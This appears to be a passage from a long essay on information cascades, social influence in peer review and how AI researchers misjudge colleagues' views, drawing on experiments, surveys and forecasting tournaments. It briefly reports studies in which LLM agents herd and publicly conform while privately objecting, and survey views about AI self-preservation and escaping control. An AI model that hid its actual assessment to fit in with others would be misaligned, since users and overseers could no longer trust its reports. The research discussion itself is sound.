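They then divided the population into a majority and a minority who listen mainly to their own side. Even without AI, such a population gives the majority's evidence too much weight. An AI system that updates quickly learns this imbalance from current beliefs, feeds it back to everyone, and then trains on the result. When ρ is below a certain value, practically no weighting of the training data improves the consensus across the whole range of conditions they considered, though some weightings do when ρ is higher. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely on the system equally, giving the majority more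 than 80% of the training weight makes the consensus worse at any level of segregation. Giving the minority extra weight helps only when segregation is moderate.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that several local systems, each trained on the beliefs of the people who know most about one topic, improved learning on every topic compared with having no AI system. Replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. For AI results, the nearest equivalent to a local system might be a tool that draws mainly on people who build and run benchmarks. A general chatbot that searches the web is closer to the fast global system, because it can summarise the day's coverage within hours and some of that coverage may itself come from chatbots.

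The model's least realistic assumption is that no new evidence arrives after the start. People in the model can only share what they already know, whereas researchers get new AI systems and new tests every few weeks, which give them repeated chances to discover that the consensus was wrong.

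## Experiments on social influence and scientific prestige

In cascade models, people weigh others' choices against their own evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Real people may give others' choices too much weight, which lets early mistakes spread, or too little, which makes them miss what others have found. Experimenters have looked for both errors, first among students guessing the contents of urns and later among scientists reviewing papers.

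### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, recreated the queue from the models with real people. They chose at random between an urn with two light balls and one dark ball and an urn with the opposite mix. One after another, people drew a ball in private, announced which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. A draw indicates the right urn two times in three. If the first two people both name the light urn, the third should follow them whatever she draws. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with one another, and again observed substantial cascades.

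Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 such experiments to test whether people follow others as often as they should. For each situation that arose often enough, he calculated how often a person's own evidence was wrong, given everything that person had seen. When people would have earned more by going against their own evidence, they went against it only 44% of the time. The average person did so only when the odds that her evidence was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified it. In Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, participants in these situations earned 53% of what was possible, hardly more than they would have by choosing at random. *The Wisdom Of Others*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the study and its 29,923 decisions, concluded that we "too often neglect the wisdom of others".

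Part of this apparent stubbornness came from how Weizsäcker calculated the reliability of a ball. The experimenters had told participants how reliable a ball was, but he estimated it from the balls that people happened to draw, which by luck were sometimes much better or worse than stated. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in their comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that in four sets of experimental conditions his figures implied that the first person in the queue, who had nobody to follow, should bet against her own ball. They also simulated players who judge the odds correctly but occasionally make mistakes. Under Weizsäcker's method, these players appeared to be right 61% of the time when following others was best, compared with 88% under a method that used the stated reliability.

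Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then applied the corrected method to 30,683 real decisions, about 95% of them from the same experiments. People followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, and kept to their own evidence in 92% of the cases where that was better. They needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before they would go against the evidence of their own ball. Their mistakes cost them little, since they earned 87% of the possible amount in the first kind of case and 93% in the second. The experiments therefore support a mild version of Weizsäcker's conclusion, in which people follow others somewhat too little.

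Someone who trusts the ball she drew too much earns less, but later people can learn from her guess, so agreement among real people guessing in turn reflects more evidence than it would in the models. Outside the laboratory, however, people aren't told how reliable each person's evidence is. A researcher who tries a new AI model on a dozen problems has to guess how reliable the trial is, and may defer to others more or less than these participants did.

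### Parallel histories of the same songs

Anyone who studies how an opinion became popular can observe only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. They randomly assigned each participant either to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent group as the measure of its quality.

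The team ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, they appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more, on average, between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both the inequality and the differences between worlds were larger in the second experiment.

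Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible. In the *New York Times* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

Comparing the worlds revealed how much luck had contributed to the hits. Within any one world, visitors seemed to agree about music, and the hits seemed to have earned their place. Someone looking back at the dominant interpretation of an AI result likewise sees only one history. Broad agreement looks like proof that this interpretation was always going to win, and there is no second history to compare, in which another interpretation had the early lead.

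Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity would last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the true popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 people, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs eventually recovered, and the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

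In the original worlds, downloads also moved somewhat closer to the independent ranking over time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) splits each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compares each half with that ranking. The average correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half in the first experiment, and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. The later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of the 16 worlds. When the list was sorted by popularity, though, the choices of the first 30 people still predicted later popularity better than the songs' quality did.

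Some of the apparent conformity in the sorted list may only be convenience. People tend to pick items near the top of any list, and Hashemi and colleagues note that without this habit the influence of the download counts might look substantially weaker. In news about AI, a headline figure likewise has an advantage over a footnote, even among readers who do not care what others think.

The correction depended on visitors listening to songs and judging for themselves, which took a few minutes. Checking an interpretation of a benchmark score takes longer and can cost thousands of dollars, so a mistaken interpretation has a better chance of keeping its lead than a mediocre song. Taste in music also has no right answer. Similar experiments on policy issues are a little closer to the case of AI. Macy and colleagues (2019) found that a party's supporters could favor a position in one trial and oppose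 it in another, depending on the early choices.

### Estimates that converge without improving

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities with known values, such as the population density of Switzerland or the number of murders there in a year. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some students learned nothing about the others' answers, some saw the group's average and some saw every individual estimate. Among those who saw other people's answers, estimates converged and confidence grew, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

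A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 120, 150 and 190. Their average is 120. If each then moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 90, 100, 120, 135 and 155. The range has halved from 130 to 65, and the average is still 120. The underlying relation is exact:

average squared error of individuals = (error of the group's average)² + variance of the guesses

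In the example, the left side falls from 2,600 to 950, while the group's part of it stays at 400. Most individuals are now better informed, so copying was sensible for them. But an outsider who takes the narrower range as a sign of precision is worse off, because 100 was well inside the original range and is close to the edge of the new one. The same could happen to published forecasts of AI progress if forecasters read one another's numbers before giving their own.

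Social influence can change a group's average estimate. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola had people revise their estimates after seeing those of a few neighbours. When everyone had equally many connections, the group's average became more accurate, because the people furthest from the truth tended to revise the most. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, so whether the average improved depended on how good that estimate was. A field in which most people read the same few commentators resembles this second network.

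### Whether people discount copied opinions

Copying would do less damage if people discounted agreement they knew came from copying. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several news articles about whether Japan's economy would improve. The favourable articles each cited a different primary source for some readers and all cited the same one for others. Both groups became about equally confident that the economy would improve.

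Richardson and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with a simpler task. An urn holds 80% red balls and 20% blue, or the reverse. Several informants each draw a ball and say which colour they think is more common. In one version informants hear the answers given before theirs, while in the other each tells only the participant. When all the informants named the same colour, participants trusted them equally in both versions. When asked which version was more informative, 35–40% of participants chose each one and about 25% thought it made no difference. In another experiment, participants became sceptical only when one of three informants disagreed or when all three had looked at the same ball.

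If the informants reason perfectly, three private reports of "red" make the odds 64 to 1 that red is more common. If they hear one another and settle ties with a coin flip, the second report adds only a little and the third adds nothing, so the odds are 6 to 1. But the participants may have been less naive than this comparison suggests. As Richardson and colleagues point out, to see that the second set of reports is weaker evidence, participants had to do a hard calculation and assume that every informant would trust the earlier speakers over the ball they drew themselves. The pooled cascade experiments show that people often go with their own ball. If everyone did so, the two versions would be equally informative, so the real difference lies between zero and the gap calculated above.

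Participants might also find social motives easier to recognise than statistical ones. To test this, Richardson and colleagues described a five-person engineering team choosing between two model airplanes. Four members privately preferred the blue design, and the one who preferred yellow voted first. The experimenters told some participants that this person was "very popular". Participants predicted how each later member would vote and what that member would privately believe. In a second experiment, participants saw only the votes, all for yellow, and said which design they thought was better. In a third, the member who preferred yellow spoke last.

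Participants expected both the emerging consensus and the first speaker's status to make public votes differ from private beliefs. They trusted a unanimous vote more when they thought it better reflected what the voters believed. People can therefore discount agreement when they see a reason for insincerity. But people who repeat a figure from a shared source usually believe it, so others have no such reason to discount their agreement.

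### A famous name on the same paper

None of these experiments involved experts working in their own field, who might be expected to judge a claim on its merits. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. For this comparison, the invitation named no author so that fame could not affect who agreed to take part.

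When the paper carried Smith's name, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's. If a journal sent the paper to three such reviewers, the chance that none would recommend rejection would be 46% under Smith's name and 4% under Inoua's.

Some of this may be sensible deference. Reviewers cannot check everything in a paper, and a laureate's record is evidence that the parts they skip are sound. Even the penalty for Inoua's name could be justified, because an anonymous paper might be by someone eminent, and an unknown author's name rules that out. But an editor consults several reviewers to get separate judgments, and a famous name pushes them all in the same direction. The editor may already have taken the name into account, in which case it counts several times.

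The experiment used one paper and one very famous economist, so the size of the effect may not be typical. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, by Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, reports a broader test at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. For each paper, two reviewers saw the authors' names and two did not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for those from top universities and 2.10 for those from top companies. A multiplier of 2.10 would raise a 30% chance of a favourable recommendation to about 47%. The advantage for companies is especially relevant to AI because companies produce many of the most surprising results and publish the first interpretations of them.

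### Who speaks first in a review discussion

A prominent researcher may also influence a field by speaking early. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, by Stelmakh and colleagues, reports a test for such an effect at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main venues for AI research. At ICML, several reviewers write separate reviews of a paper. They can then read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online, after which a more senior researcher recommends a decision. If reviewers herd toward the first opinion, papers should be accepted more often when the discussion opens with praise than when it opens with criticism.

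The trial included more than 2,000 reviewers and more than 1,500 papers whose outcome was in doubt. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the senior researcher to have the most favourable reviewer open the discussion, and for the other half, the least favourable. The two halves were otherwise comparable, so any difference in acceptance rates would have come from who spoke first. Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of a difference.

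With about 750 papers in each half of the trial, a simple comparison of acceptance rates has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so an effect as large as the one from Smith's name would have been obvious. A difference of two or three points could have been missed, especially since the organisers could only ask a particular person to speak first, and some discussions will have started differently. Strong herding on the first speaker is therefore unlikely in discussions of this kind, though weak herding remains possible.

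Scientists can be influenced by others' opinions even after committing to their own, though committing first probably makes them less susceptible. *Social Influence Among Experts* (2019) reports an experiment in which Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to score research proposals. After the reviewers had given their scores, the experimenters showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers and allowed them to revise. The reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time. Those with the highest academic standing revised less often, which suggests that in a group of mixed standing, the views of eminent members would be more likely to persist than those of others.

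The medical faculty were told that colleagues had judged a proposal differently, which looked like new evidence, whereas reviewers in both halves of the ICML trial could read the same reviews and only the order of speaking changed. In the cascade models, the first speaker has a lot of influence because everyone's evidence stays private. Once everyone has written down their reasons and can read everyone else's, speaking first adds little influence. The ICML result fits that explanation, although the trial did not test it directly.

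Members of the same team found a clear effect at the same conference when they told reviewers that another venue had already rejected a paper. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2021), which involved 133 novice reviewers, those who were told this scored the paper 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale.

| Experiment | What varied | When reviewers learned of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | The author's name on one finance paper | Before reading | 23% recommended rejection with the laureate's name, 65% with the novice's |
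| Tomkins and colleagues | Whether reviewers saw authors' names | Before reading | Odds of a favourable recommendation 2.10 times as high for top companies |
| *Prior and Prejudice* | News of an earlier rejection | Before reading | Scores 0.78 points lower out of ten |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Invented scores from other reviewers | After giving their own score | 47% of scores revised |
| Stelmakh and colleagues | Who opened the discussion | After writing their own review | No detectable difference in acceptance |

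Timing and new information both seem to matter, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to separate their effects. A name on a paper also gives reviewers information about the author's record, whereas the first speakers in the ICML trial were chosen for their opinion of the paper, not their fame. The result might have been different if a laureate had opened some of the discussions.

Most people hear the company's interpretation of a new AI model first, so their situation is closer to the first three rows. The ICML result gives a reason to think it would help if researchers wrote down their own impression of a result before reading what others make of it, and then compared reasons.

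### Populations of AI agents

Experimenters have begun to run similar studies on AI systems. Hashemi and colleagues recreated the music market with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. The agents read song lyrics and recommended the songs they preferred. When they could see recommendation counts, their choices moved further from their independent choices than people's had in the original experiment. With the songs in random order, the shift was about nine times as large on average. The agents' later choices did not consistently correct it. In Chupilkin (2026), *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, agents chose which of 114 economics papers to read. Giving a paper five fictitious earlier selections raised the share of later agents who chose it from 14.45% to 60%.

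*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave agents a private objection to a policy and then had them discuss it as a group. Depending on the model, 64–94% conformed, meaning that they did not oppose the policy in public, even if their remarks were neutral. The instructions told these agents that they wanted to fit in and that most others agreed with the policy, but 52–92% still conformed when both statements were removed.

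These results are relevant to what may happen when AI systems choose papers or summarise news for people. They are not evidence about human researchers, because the agents have no careers or reputations to protect, their conformity varies greatly between models, and hundreds of copies of one model are much more alike than hundreds of people.

### An experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments randomises who first interprets a real AI result. Some researchers have randomised which papers are promoted on social media, but that changes how many people see a paper without changing how it is explained to them. A company announces a result to everyone at once, usually with its own explanation, so no comparison group hears a different explanation first.

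A suitable experiment would need a result that is not yet public. The experimenters could divide AI researchers into groups, give every group the same scores and logs, and vary whether the first interpretation came from the developer, a famous critic or an unknown graduate student. Each researcher would record a private opinion before and after the group's discussion. If the groups settled on different interpretations, the first speaker would be the likely cause. If they all settled on the same interpretation, the evidence was probably the cause, unless the researchers had started with the same assumptions. Finding out which groups were right would take longer because it depends on how the system performs on later tests.

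## What AI experts believe and what they think others believe

To find out whether AI researchers publicly accept views that few of them privately hold, someone has to ask them both whether they agree with a statement and how many of their colleagues they think agree. If the predictions differ from the answers, researchers are wrong about what their colleagues believe.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

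For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they believed and what they thought other researchers believed. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. The idea came from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that a field's accepted wisdom may reflect what most people think most people think.

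Respondents read statements on controversial issues and agreed or disagreed with each one, fully or weakly. They could decline to take a side, but they had no neutral option. After each group of statements, they predicted what percentage of respondents would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges that ran from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team replaced each range with its midpoint and averaged the predictions. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results below come from those 327, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who met that condition.

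| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Researchers should use more insights from related disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
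| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 31–38% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The claim about scaling was that, with the computing power and data that might exist this century, larger versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP. The share of respondents who agreed and the share they predicted would agree differed by 30 points, the widest gap in the survey. Respondents also overestimated how happy their colleagues were with benchmarks. More than 80% of respondents wanted to use more insights from related disciplines, but only 11% predicted that so many would.

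In most of these errors, respondents overestimated support for the approach behind the most famous models of the time, such as GPT-3, or underestimated support for the alternatives. Confidence did not indicate accuracy. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, slightly more than those at any other confidence level.

### Whether this was pluralistic ignorance

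On scaling, 83% of those who took a side rejected the claim, but the average prediction was that nearly half would accept it. This comes close to pluralistic ignorance, but the predicted share fell short of a majority. The result on dubious research just meets the definition, because two thirds doubted the value of most published work while the average prediction was that slightly more than half would defend it. On benchmarks, respondents knew which side had the majority and misjudged only its size.

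The survey does not show why people misjudged their colleagues' views. In Timur Kuran's account of preference falsification, people hide their doubts to protect their reputations, and Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's scientific standards may be less likely to speak publicly. But researchers could misjudge their colleagues even if nobody hid anything. They learn about one another largely from papers, and someone who reports a benchmark score because reviewers expect one may still think the field relies too much on benchmarks. About three quarters of respondents also followed research on Twitter, where prominent and controversial voices reach more people.

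Another possible explanation is that people who have no idea what their colleagues think guess about 50%, which makes any large majority look smaller than it is. This could explain much of the gap on scaling, where the average prediction was 47%. It cannot explain the result on linguistic structure, where half of respondents agreed but the average prediction was well below half. Nor can it explain why the average prediction was 36% when 50% thought that most research on explainable models was on the wrong track. In both cases the average prediction was farther from 50% than the actual share, so respondents must have had some mistaken impression of their colleagues.

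Wording may also explain part of the gap. A respondent who rejected the claim about "practically any important problem" may have read it carefully when giving her own view, but pictured scaling enthusiasts when predicting other people's answers. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may reflect loyalty to a camp more than considered belief. They argue that this affects the answers and the predictions equally, but it may not, because people know their own reasons better than other people's.

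The sample was also unrepresentative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. Respondents may have been more sceptical than the field as a whole, which probably explains some of the differences between the predictions and the survey results, but is unlikely to explain all of them. For sampling alone to turn 47% support for the scaling claim into 17%, opponents would have to be more than four times as likely as supporters to answer the survey. Even among industry researchers, 68% agreed with the claim about related disciplines, well above the average prediction of 53%.

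Respondents predicted some results accurately, including the almost even split on whether language models could understand language. They also knew that the importance of AGI was controversial. Michael and colleagues point out that publishing these results makes both controversies common knowledge. A researcher who has read the survey has less excuse for writing as if everyone agreed on either question.

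### What later surveys found

Two later surveys collected researchers' own opinions but did not compare them with researchers' predictions of what their colleagues believed. The surveys therefore cannot show whether the misperceptions of 2022 have lasted, but they show how much opinions vary.

The larger one comes from a team at University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and that researchers' opinions are much more diverse than the debate suggests. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).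 Only 3.4% gave existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a correction to the attention that the press and policymakers give existential risk.

The 3.4% figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. The team put concerns about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate groups. Adding these to existential risk would give up to 10.4%, about the same share as named malicious use. More importantly, a person's greatest worry may not be their only serious one. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century could still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

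The survey is good evidence that researchers' worries vary, but not that a few voices dominate the debate. To show that, the team would have had to measure who gets quoted and compare those people's views with researchers' answers. The claim is more a premise of the study than a result, though it is plausible, and most respondents did agree that the technology industry has too large a role in setting research priorities.

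A much smaller survey seems at first to show two camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 respondents rate statements about AI and looked for pairs of beliefs that went together. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated and people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

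Beliefs can cluster even when the people who hold them do not fall into distinct groups. Height and weight, for example, are strongly correlated, but people do not divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Many of Field's respondents fit neither description neatly. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

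Larger samples also suggest that experts hold more than two kinds of opinion. When Michael and colleagues looked for patterns across all their questions, the most important one, enthusiasm or scepticism about scale, explained only 11.7% of the variation in answers, and they needed 34 patterns to explain 80%. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

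Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research worried less about catastrophe. Of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% thought that people could always turn an AI system off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The reverse is equally possible, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The connection was also often weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would seek similar means such as survival, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

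Midway through Field's survey, respondents also read a short article, either an argument about AI risk or an ordinary news story. Their opinions hardly changed after reading either one, though with 87 people remaining after this stage, the survey could have missed a small effect. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, and Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the work, so their average answers are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

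### How much the question matters

Different surveys seem to support opposite claims about whether AI researchers fear a catastrophe. Only 3.4% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents gave existential risk as their greatest worry. In the 2022 survey, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. In Field's survey, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The samples differ, but one person could consistently think that AI could plausibly cause such a catastrophe and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and still name misinformation as their greatest worry.

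Questions about AGI produce a similar spread.

| Survey | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | AGI is inevitable | 51% |
| Field | Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), as O'Donovan and colleagues report it | Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% |

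The AAAI result, from a survey of 475 people, is compatible with the 51% result, because a researcher may think that present methods will not reach AGI and that somebody will eventually find methods that do. Yet one headline could describe the AAAI result as experts rejecting the idea that AGI is coming, while another could describe the 51% as experts calling AGI inevitable. The AAAI result also doesn't refute the belief that scaling is useful, since larger models could be a necessary part of a system that also needs new ideas.

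The answer options in a survey can affect whether a field appears divided or shows a clear majority. O'Donovan and colleagues let people neither agree nor disagree that AGI is inevitable, and 25% chose that option. Agreement was 51% among all respondents and 68% among those who took a side.

Low response rates add further uncertainty. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about 5% of those invited finished. If people who consider AGI inevitable were one and a half times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share who hold that view would be about 41%, not the 51% the survey found. All three surveys also drew most of their respondents from universities rather than companies. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey months before o3's high score on ARC-AGI in December 2024, so even a perfect sample would not show what researchers think now.

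### The same word for different things

Respondents to the AGI questions may also have understood the term differently. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined because any definition would have put some people off. O'Donovan and colleagues left it undefined too. Field defined it as a system better than the best human scientists at scientific, technical and mathematical research. Such a system might be very bad at managing a hotel's bookings. It would then be AGI by Field's definition but not by ARC Prize's, which requires the ability to acquire any skill a person can.

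In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus". People disagree about what AGI would be, how to pursue it and whether it is desirable, but journalists, companies and researchers use the term so often that it sounds familiar, and listeners assume that everyone is working towards the same thing. Some of the disagreement reflects different values. OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which makes economic value central in a way that other definitions do not.

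The argument does not require everyone to agree on a definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare AGI to privacy and fairness, which people also define in conflicting ways. They note that disputes over such terms can be useful, but object to hiding them. They recommend that researchers state specific goals and pursue several of them, instead of treating AGI as the field's only goal.

They make a strong case that definitions of AGI vary, but a weaker one that researchers are unaware of this. The 2022 respondents knew that their colleagues disagreed about AGI's importance, though someone could know this without realising that those colleagues mean different things by the term. Outsiders, who see the term in headlines without a definition, are probably easier to mislead.

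People can also seem to disagree more than they do when they use the same word differently. Greg Brockman and ARC Prize disagreed partly about what GPT-6 Astra could do outside puzzle games and partly about what a system must do to count as AGI. More tests could settle only the first question.

### Four months of argument

A forecasting tournament, unlike most surveys, can show whether people change their minds after hearing the other side, and its forecasts can later be compared with what happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at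 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%.

The organisers gave participants incentives to share their best arguments and persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had substantially changed the other's views. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), reports that participants had exchanged millions of words and disagreed most about AI. It describes their failure to converge as a scientific puzzle, because rational people who learn one another's reasons should usually move closer to agreement.

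The Zurich students' estimates of population density did converge after they saw a few of other people's estimates. The students had little reason to care about their first guesses and would soon learn the right answers. The tournament's participants had thought about their subjects for years, and nobody could tell them who was right about 2100. People may readily follow others on unfamiliar questions but hardly at all on questions central to their work.

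The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, followed it with a more intensive project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 200. If everyone had given both sides equal weight, they would have met at about 10% by averaging the probabilities, or at about 1.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, but the groups did not converge on either figure. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of contact with opposing views could not explain the dispute, because the project had supplied plenty of both without changing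 opinions dramatically.

The institute had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most researchers. Some of their disagreement was about timing. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. People who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress may therefore share some fears about where AI will end up but give very different estimates of the risk by 2100.

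Each side in this stubborn disagreement may have relied heavily on its own community rather than thinking independently. People who go to work on existential risk probably considered it serious beforehand, and they then spend years among colleagues who agree. Forecasters who are unmoved by the other side's arguments may have judged the question carefully for themselves or deferred to their own side, and readers cannot tell which from the forecasts alone.

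### Which forecasts came true

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

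| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, these ratios favour the specialists' view of AI progress, but by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying them gives, because the questions were not independent. Language models improved faster than expected in general, which raised all four results. The four questions may therefore provide little more evidence than one would.

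Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better, on average, than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula either. The median's advantage over individuals is what one would expect if people's errors partly cancelled out, and it is a practical reason to value disagreement among forecasters.

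The results also did not show whose fears about the future were more reasonable. People who had predicted the near term more accurately were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the rest. A sceptic could accept that AI had improved faster than she expected and still doubt that it would escape human control, because benchmark scores bear on only one part of the argument that it would.

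These forecasts date from almost the same months as the NLP survey, which found that researchers thought their colleagues had great faith in scaling. If the tournament's specialists and superforecasters had shared this enthusiasm, they would probably have predicted test scores that were too high, but their forecasts were too low. The comparison is rough because the two projects involved different people. It is also a reason not to assume that a quiet majority must be right. Most NLP researchers doubted that scale would solve everything, and they may have been correct, but people who expected larger models to improve quickly were closer to the truth about these tests.

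### A panel that answers again

The institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts questions to AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variation = average uncertainty within each person's forecast + disagreement between people's forecasts

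If everyone had copied one forecaster, the second part would be zero, however uncertain that forecaster was. Murphy and colleagues found that each part made up roughly half of the total. If the forecasts follow bell curves, this means that the best guesses of two randomly chosen experts would differ, on average, by slightly more than the standard deviation of either expert's own forecast. The panel has not settled on one view of the future, and the great majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

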